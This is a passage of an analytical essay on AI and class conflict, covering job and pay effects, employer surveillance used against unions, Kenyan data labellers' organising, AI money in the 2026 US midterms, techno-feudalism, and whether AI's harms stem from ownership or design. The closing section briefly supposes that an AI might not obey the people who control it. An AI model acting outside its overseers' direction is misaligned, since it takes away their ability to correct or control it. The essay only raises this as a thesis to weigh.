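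Doctorow's argument is weaker where it relies on AI being incompetent. He told his audience that AI can't do your job, but that a salesman can persuade your boss to replace you with it. The technology writer Miessler replied in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* (2025) that Doctorow completely misunderstands what AI is and where it is going. Miessler was right about where AI is going, as the past year's progress on freelance projects shows. But the idea of the reverse centaur doesn't depend on Doctorow's scepticism about AI's abilities. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), a review of his book, adopts the idea while rejecting his cynicism about people who worry that AI itself may be dangerous.

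He also expected technology companies to target senior programmers first, because they are expensive and outspoken. Companies may well want to, but so far employment has fallen among the youngest workers in exposed occupations and grown among older ones. Pay has followed a similar pattern. Azar and colleagues estimate a relative fall in starting pay by 2026 of about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones, with no statistically detectable fall for senior ones. If AI had already captured experts' know-how, their pay should have fallen too.

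AI may harm people who are still learning a job more than people who already know it. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. An adult who can already do arithmetic loses no skill by using one and gets her answers faster, but a child who has not learned to add may use it to avoid learning. Similarly, an experienced lawyer can hand routine contracts to AI and still recognise a bad one, but a trainee who never drafts a contract may not learn how.

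That would be deskilling across generations, but it remains a prediction, and it would take years to show up in the pay of senior staff. Studies that find larger productivity gains for less skilled workers suggest that AI can also teach skills, or at least make up for missing ones. The age pattern in pay also doesn't fully fit the prediction, because among people in junior positions, pay fell at least as much for those over 40 as for those in their twenties.

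### Software that manages people

Managers could already hand much of their work to software before ChatGPT. Protean's *The Workplace Arms Race* (2025) quotes a description of the Amazon warehouse as "the archetypal algorithmic workplace". *Algorithmic Management* sets out three levels of such systems, based on how much room they leave for human managers: software that prompts a manager to step in, software that runs without needing one, and software that a manager can't overrule.

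Critics say employers can also use this monitoring against unions. "These algorithmic tools aren't just whips, they're also bazookas," Wiggin told The American Prospect (2025). His study, *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), used court documents and interviews with 42 workers to examine Amazon's campaign against a union at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. He found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices it used to manage workers. It also eased the software's usual demands during the campaign, which he calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". This made the job more bearable while workers were deciding whether they needed a union.

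Reiber and colleagues found similar tactics at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Some workers spent a whole shift at one station without contact with colleagues, which made it hard to discuss a union. Employers used scheduling software to move union supporters to other shops. Amazon sent anti-union messages through the app that warehouse staff use for work, often to their personal phones. During strikes, it could send orders to other sites and find replacement drivers through Amazon Flex, its app for gig workers.

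Amazon also tried to predict where workers would organise. Documents leaked in 2020 described a map that ranked the shops of Whole Foods, a grocery chain Amazon owns, by their risk of unionising. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) reports that the map combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to human resources, safety violations and the distance to the nearest union office. A company with such a map can fix a grievance or start an anti-union campaign at one shop before its workers have held a meeting.

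The bargaining example shows why an employer might pay to stop workers organising. Suppose AI could replace any one worker at a profit of 30, but the employer would make only 10 per worker if everyone stopped work together. Each worker earns 55 when bargaining alone and could get 65 when bargaining together, so the employer would gain by spending up to 10 per worker to prevent organising. Frerick and colleagues cite an estimate from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to unions, that American employers spend more than $1.5 billion a year on avoiding unions. Statements to investors contain very little about wanting weaker workers, but this spending is direct evidence that many employers want them, even if only because it is profitable.

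The evidence that surveillance defeats unions is weaker. Amazon workers at Bessemer voted against the union in 2021 and again in 2022, but workers at the company's JFK8 warehouse in New York voted for one in April 2022. Reiber and colleagues report that the JFK8 workers still had no contract, so winning the vote had not given them much power over the company. But the different results at the two warehouses show that Amazon's systems can't reliably prevent workers from organising.

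Reiber and colleagues also chose cases where technology was already known to have played a part. They have worked as union organisers, and they deliberately left out employers' statements, which they distrust. They disclose all of this. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it can't show how common the tactics are or whether any of them changed the result of a vote.

Frerick and colleagues give figures from surveys of union organisers, in which the proportion of union elections where the employer used electronic surveillance rose from 14 per cent in 1999 to 32 per cent in 2021. Organisers may miss surveillance that is well hidden, or suspect it where there is none. The whole increase came before ChatGPT was released, so language models did not cause it.

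### What language models add to surveillance

Older software is good at counting parcels, keystrokes and minutes away from a desk, but much worse at understanding what people say. In 2022, Amazon was reportedly considering a chat app for staff that would block messages containing words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". Workers could easily get round such a filter by writing "onion", or by suggesting that everyone meet after work to talk about money, but a language model could recognise what they meant.

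AI could also let employers read every message their workers send. If 1,000 office workers each send 40 messages a day and a supervisor needs ten seconds per message, reading all 40,000 takes 111 hours, or a full day's work for 14 people. No company would normally pay for that, and until now this expense has given office workers some privacy. Software that costs a hundredth of a cent per message could read them all for $4 a day, and the employer could tell it to look for boredom, disloyalty or talk of a strike.

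There is much more evidence that employers could use AI to weaken workers than that they are doing so. Frerick and colleagues' examples include a February 2026 report that Burger King would use AI to check whether its employees say "please" and "thank you", and hiring systems that analyse applicants' language and emotional tone. These are closer to what critics fear, but counting the word "please" needs only speech recognition, and companies were selling software that scored people's tone long before ChatGPT. Hayes may be right that employers use AI to control workers far more often than to replace them, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do either.

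Monitoring also has legitimate uses. Employers say they need it to ensure safety, prevent theft and measure performance accurately, and some workers would rather have a consistent record of their work than depend on a supervisor's favouritism. These uses can be hard to separate from others. For example, a camera installed to prevent accidents also records who talks to whom.

Workers also find ways round the software, for example by pretending to use AI tools. Protean's article argues that no mixture of rewards and punishments can guarantee obedience, because workers are too stubborn and crafty. That argument was stronger when the software could only measure activity, since a worker can fool such a program by keeping her mouse moving. She will find it harder to fool one that reads her work and compares it with what she was supposed to do.

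### The people who train AI

The people who label data for AI companies, or rate their models' answers, often work for contractors in poorer countries. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, spent eight hours a day describing each frame of pornographic videos for an AI data company. He then started a second job writing messages for sex chatbots that were supposedly AI. Software assigned him a character for each customer, a man with one and a woman with another.

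Asia was thus an especially strange kind of reverse centaur, because a computer directed him to imitate a computer that was imitating a person. After months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and could no longer have sex with his wife. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

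According to Koebler, data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. This is a reporter's summary, not a wage survey, and it doesn't show how the pay compares with other work in Nairobi. Defenders of outsourcing would say that people take these jobs because the alternatives are worse. That is probably true of many of them, and closing the contractors' offices would not help them. But the lack of better alternatives also explains why the pay is so low, because it leaves workers with little power to bargain, particularly when their employer could move the work to another country. Even if the alternatives are worse, an employer should still provide counselling to people who look at violent or sexual material all day.

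Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for data workers to improve their position, because workers who are forbidden to discuss their work can't easily compare pay, warn each other about a contractor or find out that others have the same symptoms. Amazon's warehouses separate workers physically, and these contracts have a similar effect without any software. Dachwitz reports that when data workers from several countries met online in November 2026, an experienced organiser from Venezuela told newcomers that the most important thing was to break the isolation.

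Kenyan workers have been organising for several years. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* reports that moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 after complaints about conditions at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. Sama, which has worked for Meta and OpenAI, has been sued repeatedly over low pay and psychological harm. In February 2026, the Data Labelers Association held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum to recruit members and help them tell their stories.

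They have also begun to pressure companies from abroad. Martial (2026) reports in *Workers' internationalism in action* that in October 2026 the telecommunications branch of the CGT, a large French union federation, worked with Kenyan organisations to serve a formal notice on Téléperformance over conditions for its workers in Kenya. Téléperformance has more than 400,000 staff worldwide, but it is a French company, so the CGT can challenge it at home, where a union is harder to ignore. However, a formal notice is only a demand, which the company may refuse.

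The meeting in November launched Data Workers United, a network that plans to train data workers, support their disputes and hold a world congress in autumn 2027. It is encouraged by works councils that moderators have set up in Germany at TikTok and two outsourcing firms, and by the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded, is one of the two organisations behind it. Data Workers United gets its money from a philanthropic body in the network of Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, and his wife Pam, which is awkward because the movement opposes rule by tech billionaires.

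These campaigns have so far organised workers, but none of the reports describes a substantial pay rise. The German and Spanish examples also come from countries where workers have much stronger legal rights than in Kenya. The business of sending unpleasant work to people with few alternatives existed before generative AI. Téléperformance grew out of call centres, and social media companies were using outside moderators well before ChatGPT. Generative AI has given that business another product to sell and made its workers more important to some of the richest companies in the world. If enough of them stopped work at once, AI companies would have trouble training models, but so far the contractors have found replacements.

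## Are there two opposed classes in the conflict over AI?

A class war needs an owning class whose members want much the same things and a working class whose members want something different. It is not obvious that either exists in the conflict over AI. During 2026, the industry's founders and investors paid for rival campaigns in the same congressional races, while AI helped some workers and probably kept others from being hired.

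### The billionaires and the White House

*Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* (Hart-Landsberg, 2026), which first appeared in the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, makes the fullest recent case that AI's owners form a ruling group. It starts with the "PayPal Mafia", a loose circle of people who founded or ran PayPal, and picks out Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and David Sacks as the most important. They have stayed close and invest in the same companies. Thiel's Founders Fund and Sacks's Craft Ventures have both invested in Musk's SpaceX and xAI, as has Andreessen Horowitz, the largest American venture capital fund, whose founders never belonged to the PayPal circle. Because of these shared investments, several billionaires gain if SpaceX wins a government contract.

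These men also have connections in government. Vice-President JD Vance once worked at Thiel's fund Mithril Capital, Fortune (2024) reported, and Thiel put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, according to The New York Review of Books. Sacks was the White House's "AI and Crypto Czar" until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. A New York Times analysis, quoted in AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'*, found that he had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. He then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, whose first appointees included only one scientist, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

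Hart-Landsberg says tech billionaires have won corporate tax cuts, subsidies for chip makers and data centres, and a larger role for AI in the armed forces. He also says they owe much of this success to President Trump, who largely shares their agenda. Trump cut corporate taxes in 2017, when most of Silicon Valley opposed him, so a second round of cuts is poor evidence that tech billionaires control him.

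Better evidence of tech leaders' influence comes from May 2026, when, according to Democracy Now!, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI restrictions, apparently after consulting Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg. Few workers have that kind of influence. The journalist Karen Hao told the programme that tech billionaires had "fused with the state".

Ownership is highly concentrated too. Nine of the fifteen richest people on the 2026 Forbes list are tech billionaires, according to Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*. Few companies can afford the enormous data centres needed to build the most advanced AI. Dall's Australian socialist article *Tech oligarchs, capitalism and the AI arms race* cites a projection that the six biggest investors in AI would spend $750 billion in 2026, more than Ireland's yearly output.

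The economist Paul Krugman, who is not a Marxist, thinks wealth was already concentrated when AI arrived, in an economy he calls "strongly oligarchic". He writes that the progressive taxes and strict regulation of the 1950s and 1960s would probably have contained AI's destructive effects. If he is right, governments could weaken the oligarchs by taxing them and breaking up monopolies, and might not need to take over any AI companies.

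### What the money bought

In the midterm elections of November 2026, the industry tried to use its wealth to win votes through super PACs, American campaign committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*), the amount that the six companies in Dall's projection would spend on AI in 55 minutes.

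The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Its most expensive competitive race in November was for the Senate in South Carolina, where linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

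Super PACs can make their results look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which AI's super PACs copied, boasted of winning 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White (2026) also reported, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, that the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most of the two industries' money came from crypto, though, so the combined figures are weaker evidence about the AI industry.

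Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October AI's super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Sledge attributes their caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Many Republicans without AI money also lost, so the results can't show that the spending had no effect, only that it could not overcome a hostile electorate. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client advice *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), tells AI companies to expect more scrutiny from Congress.

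Money may have more influence on questions that voters don't notice. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule is worth $10 billion to five companies and costs 100 million workers the same amount in total. Each company stands to gain $2 billion, so it can easily justify spending $50 million on lobbyists. Each worker stands to lose $100, which is hardly worth an evening at a public meeting. The companies can win because they are few, even if they aren't especially united or wicked.

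The fight over state AI laws shows the strength and limits of this advantage. In 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Republicans tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump issued an order meant to achieve the same result without Congress, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. States kept passing AI laws anyway, including some on how employers use AI.

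By June 2026, supporters of a federal override of state AI laws had reduced their demands and were offering more in return. A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House offered to support new online safety laws in exchange for an override, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. A class that controlled Congress would not have to bargain for the override. After the election, members of the new Congress wanted heavier regulation, though Trump could veto it, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

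The industry did better in the state capitals. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors vetoed or otherwise blocked earlier, broader bills that they thought would burden the industry, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems. Lawmakers then proposed narrower ones. A count of seats won and lost in November leaves out those vetoes.

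### Quarrels among the owners

Hart-Landsberg himself describes a split among the billionaires. Some worry that AI could wipe out humanity and want safety measures, while others want to develop it as fast as possible. He treats both views as branches of "transhumanism", the belief that technology can free people from their biological limits. Grouping them this way may be fair as a history of ideas, but in 2026 supporters of the two views spent millions of dollars opposing each other.

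Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Its biggest fight with Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In Florida, contrary to the networks' usual images, Leading the Future supported a Democratic congressman and Public First supported his Republican challenger.

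But in both fights, the networks were arguing about safety rules and who should write them, not about whether employers should be free to replace people. In Nebraska, a Public First super PAC spent about $270,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, a billionaire's son, against Dan Osborn, an independent who had led a strike at a Kellogg's factory. It may have preferred Ricketts because he supported limits on selling AI chips to China, but the more cautious wing of the industry was still willing to oppose a strike leader.

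The government has also acted against AI companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In September, Trump dismissed AI companies' calls for a slowdown. If AI companies controlled the state, it would not have taken Anthropic's best models off the market.

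Some observers think the billionaires depend on Trump more than he depends on them. According to the Hudson Institute, Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in government contracts, subsidies, loans and tax credits by February 2025, and other technology firms wanted help with antitrust cases. An article in Social Europe (2026) compares the tech billionaires at Trump's inauguration to "obedient schoolchildren". Billionaires who have to flatter Trump do not control him, though they can still benefit greatly from his presidency.

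Companies that sell AI also have different interests from companies that buy it. Suppose an AI system costs $5,000 a year to run and can do the work of an accountant who costs her employer $100,000. The seller would like to charge nearly $100,000, and the employer would like to pay little more than $5,000. A company that sells a replacement for labour also has a reason to want labour to be expensive, while employers want it to be cheap. If accountants' pay falls to $60,000, the employer saves money without buying anything, but the most the seller can charge falls to $60,000.

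In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx wrote that capitalists have little love for each other in competition but form "a veritable freemason society" against the working class. The accountant's employer and the AI company fit this description. They argue over how to divide the $95,000 that replacing her would free up, but both would oppose a law that prevented them from replacing her.

Some Marxists have a similar answer to the Anthropic case. Nicos Poulantzas argued around 1970 that a capitalist state must sometimes act against particular capitalists to protect the system as a whole. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both helping and punishing AI companies would count as serving the owning class. A fairer test is whether governments ever impose burdens on AI companies and employers together for workers' benefit. The order against Anthropic did not do this.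 State laws that restrict how employers use AI do, on a small scale, and the owners have not been able to stop them.

### Lords, vassals and techno-feudalism

Some critics think that the biggest technology companies have become a new ruling group, different from ordinary capitalists. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, called this system "technofeudalism" in a 2023 book of that name. Capitalists profit by selling things in a market, but in Varoufakis's account Amazon and Apple own the marketplace itself and charge everybody else for access, as feudal lords charged for the use of land. Apple takes up to 30 per cent of what some developers earn from their apps. He describes businesses that pay these charges as vassals, and people who give the platforms their data for nothing as serfs. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) argues that AI is both a financial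 bubble and a real source of power, and that only the left can tame Big Tech.

The theory suggests that some employers and workers are on the same side of the conflict. Suppose a translation agency could save $20 on every job by replacing its translators with AI from a company without rivals. The AI company can raise its price until it takes nearly all of the $20. The agency's owner has then dismissed her translators and is hardly any richer, so she and they have a common enemy in the AI company. *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026) divides the conflict in the same way, setting "tech-bro billionaires" against "citizens and elected representatives". An anti-oligarchy campaign can welcome the agency's owner, but a Marxist would place her on the side opposed to the translators.

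In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) tries to express the transfer of power in equations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly any mental work a person can. His main measure is the share of all income that goes to AGI's labour and capital. In the simplest version, output depends on human labour, AI labour, human-owned capital and AI capital. If their weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, AI's share is 30 per cent. If human labour's weight then falls to 0.1 and AI labour's rises to 0.5, AI's share rises to 60 per cent.

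The weights in this example decide the result, and the equation doesn't explain why they would change. The equation also fits badly with the theory in two ways. With the weights fixed, adding AI workers raises human wages, because each input makes the others more productive. And if human labour falls to zero, so does output, so AI can never replace people completely. Another of Stiefenhofer's versions lets AI substitute for people more easily. But the small elite comes from his assumption that few people own the AI, which is what critics need to show.

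Techno-feudalism also requires that the lords face no serious competition. The writer Evgeny Morozov objected in 2022 that technology giants invest and compete much as capitalists always have, and a company that spends over $100 billion a year on data centres is not living off rent. Customers can also download some models and run them elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these was only about three months behind the leading commercial models in December 2026. The agency could threaten to switch to such a model, so an AI company would struggle to take the whole $20. But the agency would still need chips and a data centre to run the model, and the owners of those may be better placed to act as lords.

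### Knowledge workers and outsiders

Workers also have conflicts among themselves. *AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) describes one of them, "AI shaming", which includes mocking people for using AI, accusing them of it without proof, and insulting human work by saying that AI could have written it. People who do this usually argue that AI is harmful, inaccurate or incapable of creativity. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, accepts that these arguments may be true but thinks they conceal a wish to protect a profession from newcomers. He argues that professionals spend years on an education that keeps other people out of their jobs, and that AI lets someone without that education do competent work.

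Sarkar compares this with the sumptuary laws that once restricted luxuries by rank. Henry VIII, for example, banned anyone below the rank of knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. Such laws are useful to the upper ranks only when other people can get the velvet. The stocking makers who broke frames because women operated them did something similar, although they were much poorer than the professionals Sarkar has in mind.

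He has good evidence that suspicion of AI use hurts outsiders. In one study he cites, AI detectors wrongly flagged over 60 per cent of essays by non-native speakers of English, compared with 5 per cent of those by native speakers. In another, people suspected freelancers with apparently East Asian profiles more often than those with white American profiles, and were less likely to hire those they suspected.

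But none of this shows that shamers want to protect their class. A novelist who sneers at a rival's AI-written book may simply think the book is bad. Sarkar says shamers may not be conscious of the class motive, which makes it hard to confirm or rule out. His examples would be stronger evidence if he had shown that people in professions exposed to AI shame its users more than people in safe professions do, or that they treat outsiders more harshly than colleagues.

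Sarkar doesn't want his argument to excuse AI companies. He warns that people could use the charge of classism to dismiss real complaints about degraded work, and says that shaming may be the only way some workers can retaliate against powerful firms. An AI company can exploit a translator who herself helps to exclude someone with less education.

He also defines class differently, by income, education and occupation. For most class-war critics, a translator and an untrained rival who uses AI belong to the same class, even if the rival takes her clients, because neither lives by owning a firm. In the 1970s, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright gave Marxists a way to describe some of these cases when he wrote that managers and some experts occupy "contradictory" class positions. For example, a senior accountant who uses AI to replace two trainees is acting for her employer, who may later use it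 to replace her.

### Does AI narrow gaps in skill?

Optimists hope that AI will help the people whom professions exclude. Sarkar cites the economist David Autor, who argues that AI could let more workers take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. The best-known early evidence for this is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during customer chats. It raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for novices and less skilled agents, but barely helped the most experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

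The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it was partly passing their methods on to novices. The company did not pay the best agents extra for this. The assistant was also much weaker than the systems of 2026, so the study can't show what current AI does to gaps in skill.

Other studies found that the result depended on the task. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved the work of below-average performers by 43 per cent and that of above-average ones by 17 per cent. But on a task designed so that the AI would go wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger businesses improved by about 15 per cent and the weaker ones did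 about 8 per cent worse. A customer-support agent can use the AI's suggested reply to a common question as it stands, but an entrepreneur has to know which question to ask and which advice to ignore.

AI can hurt beginners even when it narrows the gap in skill. Suppose a support centre has ten veterans who each handle 16 cases a day and ten novices who each handle 10, for a total of 260. AI raises each novice's output by 34 per cent, to 13.4, and doesn't help the veterans. The veterans' lead shrinks from 60 per cent to 19 per cent. But if the number of cases stays at 260, the centre needs only seven or eight novices.

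The employer could dismiss experienced workers instead, especially if they earn much more. So far, though, beginners in exposed occupations have fared worse than experienced workers in both employment and starting pay. The customer-support study does not by itself prove that AI favours the least skilled, since employers are hiring fewer beginners. For now, it supports the narrower claim that AI can help beginners who already have a job.

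### Workers who own shares

Many workers own a little of the companies that may replace them. According to the Federal Reserve, 58 per cent of American families held shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. The management writer Peter Drucker argued in 1976 that pension funds were making American workers the owners of big business, and called the result "pension fund socialism". If he was right, a fall in labour's share of income would partly be a transfer from workers' wages to their pensions.

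Whether a worker gains or loses from AI depends heavily on the size of their pension. Suppose AI raises share prices by 20 per cent and cuts pay by 5 per cent, and two workers do the same job for $60,000 a year. One is 30 and has $40,000 in shares, so she gains $8,000 once but loses $3,000 every year, and within three years she is worse off. The other is 62 and has $400,000 in shares, so he gains $80,000 and loses only $9,000 before he retires at 65. Their interests are therefore opposed, and employers' preference for experienced staff widens the division.

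Most workers are closer to the first case than the second. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside workplace pensions. Pensions also give workers very little control. A fund manager normally votes the shares on their behalf, and where the founders keep a majority, as at Anthropic, that vote hardly matters. Owning shares gives many older workers a reason to hope that AI companies prosper, but it doesn't put them among the people who decide how employers use AI.

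### Differences of sex, race and country

AI doesn't threaten all workers equally. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that in rich countries, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs were in the group most exposed to generative AI, compared with 3.5 per cent of men's, mainly because women do more clerical work. A male electrician may even earn more because of the data centres that run AI, and unions disagree over whether to welcome these centres. Dall describes residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black community in Memphis, fighting the gas turbines that power Musk's Colossus supercomputer, which they blame for respiratory problems. They live with the turbines whether or not they or their employers use his AI.

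The gap between workers in different countries may be the hardest to bridge. Data labellers in India, Venezuela and Kenya earn less than $3.50 an hour, according to Dall, and an American programmer who uses AI benefits from their low pay. If they won $15 an hour, AI companies' costs would rise, and the companies might pass some of the increase on to her employer. She might still support the labellers out of principle, or because companies that can underpay Kenyans have less need to hire people like her, but her immediate interest is in cheap software.

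E. P. Thompson argued that a class forms only through shared experience. If he was right, early divisions among workers don't prove that they can't become a class. Dall similarly calls data labelling a source of "immense potential power" that workers are slowly organising. This is a fair reply to anyone who says workers could never unite over AI, but making it means conceding that they haven't done so yet.

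### How much unity does the argument need?

The claim that employers use AI to weaken workers does not require owners to be united. Two rival translation agencies each gain by paying their translators less. Owners' disputes over safety and export controls are therefore largely irrelevant to what happens in workplaces.

The claim that owners have the political power to protect this arrangement requires them to agree on a few points, above all that employers should remain free to replace people and that governments should not take much of the resulting profit. The campaigns of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because neither AI network had to take a side on those questions. They do show that the owners' power has limits when voters care about an issue. A critic who calls the United States a complete oligarchy has to explain why its oligarchs failed to get even a ban on state AI laws through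 Congress in 2025. It would be more accurate to say that owners have unusual access and uneven influence.

Workers need much more unity than owners do. An employer can buy AI without consulting other employers, but a translator can't keep wages up by herself. AI could also make divisions among workers more damaging. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 workers go on strike and the other 20 keep working, so output falls by 80 per cent. If AI lets each of those 20 do three times as much, output falls by only 40 per cent. About 93 workers would then have to strike to cut output by 80 per cent.

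## Do the harms come from who owns AI or from the systems themselves?

Suppose all 100 of those workers joined the strike, won it and took over the company along with its AI. According to the ownership thesis, the AI could then benefit them, because the harm came from its previous owners. According to the design thesis, they would have to rebuild much of it first, because those owners' interests had shaped how it worked. According to the systems thesis, some of the gravest dangers would remain, because the AI might not do what the workers told it to.

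### Taking over the data centres

The British communist website communist.red gives perhaps the plainest version of the argument that the harms come from who owns AI. It urges workers to "seize the AI servers and data centres" and run them for themselves, and it denies that communists oppose automation. *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in the American Trotskyist newspaper Workers Vanguard, says a society run by the working class would use AI to ease drudgery, shorten the working day and speed up scientific research. Under capitalism, the article says, helpful uses such as analysing medical images are a "sideshow", because bosses use automation to dismiss as many people as possible and get more work out of the rest.

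The best argument that the harms come from ownership is that the same program can have opposite effects, so the program can't explain the difference between them. The hospital in Doctorow's example could use the same AI to catch more tumours or to dismiss nine of its ten radiologists. If software saves ten accountants a tenth of their time, their firm can dismiss one of them, or all ten can work 36 hours a week instead of 40 for the same pay. Shareholders gain only from the dismissal, which saves a salary, but accountants who owned the firm could choose the shorter week.

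The communists who make this argument assume that AI does what its owner wants. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who helps to fund the campaign for light regulation, disagrees with them about who should own AI, but he made the same assumption in a 2023 essay. He argued that people own and control AI like any other technology, so nobody needs to fear that it will decide to kill them.

### Interests built into the machine

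Marcuse objected to the ownership thesis by arguing that purposes of domination shape a machine from the start. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, gives an example. In the 1880s, the McCormick factory in Chicago, which made reaping machines, installed new equipment for moulding iron. The equipment produced worse castings at a higher cost, and the company gave it up after three years. But unskilled workers could operate it, and by then the company had used it to destroy the skilled moulders' union. A cooperative that took over the factory would have had little use for the equipment. McCormick was willing to lose money to weaken workers, whereas the statements of Aurora, JPMorgan and Anthropic don't show that those companies are.

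Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, whoever owns them. A democracy that keeps atomic bombs has to guard them with secrecy and a strict chain of command, whereas a household can run a solar panel without anyone's permission. The most advanced AI is closer to the bomb. Training it takes a huge data centre and a small group of specialists, who decide which behaviour to reward. A revolution could replace those specialists, but somebody would still have to make their decisions for everyone else. Downloadable models let more people use AI, but fewer people have the means to train it.

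Dan McQuillan, a British academic who calls himself an "AI abolitionist", goes further in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that AI extends the methods of bureaucracies that already treat some people as less deserving, and that nobody has to answer for the result. A benefits office might serve a rich district and a poor one, each with 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are committing fraud. If inspectors check 10 per cent of claims in the rich district and 20 per cent in the poor one, they will find 20 cases of fraud in the rich district and 40 in the poor one. A model trained on these totals will rate the poor district as twice as risky, and the office will send even more inspectors there. If a workers' council took over the office and kept using the model, the inspections would be just as unfair.

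But the council could also check the same proportion of claims in both districts and retrain the model on the results, which would correct this fault without abolishing AI. McQuillan's argument is stronger where a more accurate system would do more harm. Aradau and Bunz, in *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, describe such a dilemma over facial recognition. In one well-known collection of test photographs, 70 per cent of the faces were male and 80 per cent were white, so software could score well on it and still fail to recognise many other people. Better software would make fewer mistakes about black people, but it would also let the police watch them more effectively.

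An article in the Australian magazine Overland takes up the scholar Sun-ha Hong's argument that people impose predictive systems less for their output than to take power from workers. If a translation agency's software records every change a translator makes, the agency gets a detailed account of her judgement, even if the software's own translations are useless. A cooperative could partly remedy this too, by deleting the records and keeping the software.

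Aradau and Bunz think activists can sometimes build AI that defies ruling interests. Their example is VFRAME, a project that searches videos of the war in Syria for cluster munitions, which an international convention bans. Human rights researchers could not find or afford enough experts to watch thousands of hours of footage, and they wanted to spare people the distress of watching it. Armed forces use similar image recognition to find targets. The activists could borrow the technique, but they needed their own training data. They ran a model over thousands of videos, picked out useful pictures by hand and drew exact boxes around the munitions. Real examples were rare, so they also built 3D models of the weapons and placed them in simulated war zones to produce thousands of realistic images. The model improved with each round of this work.

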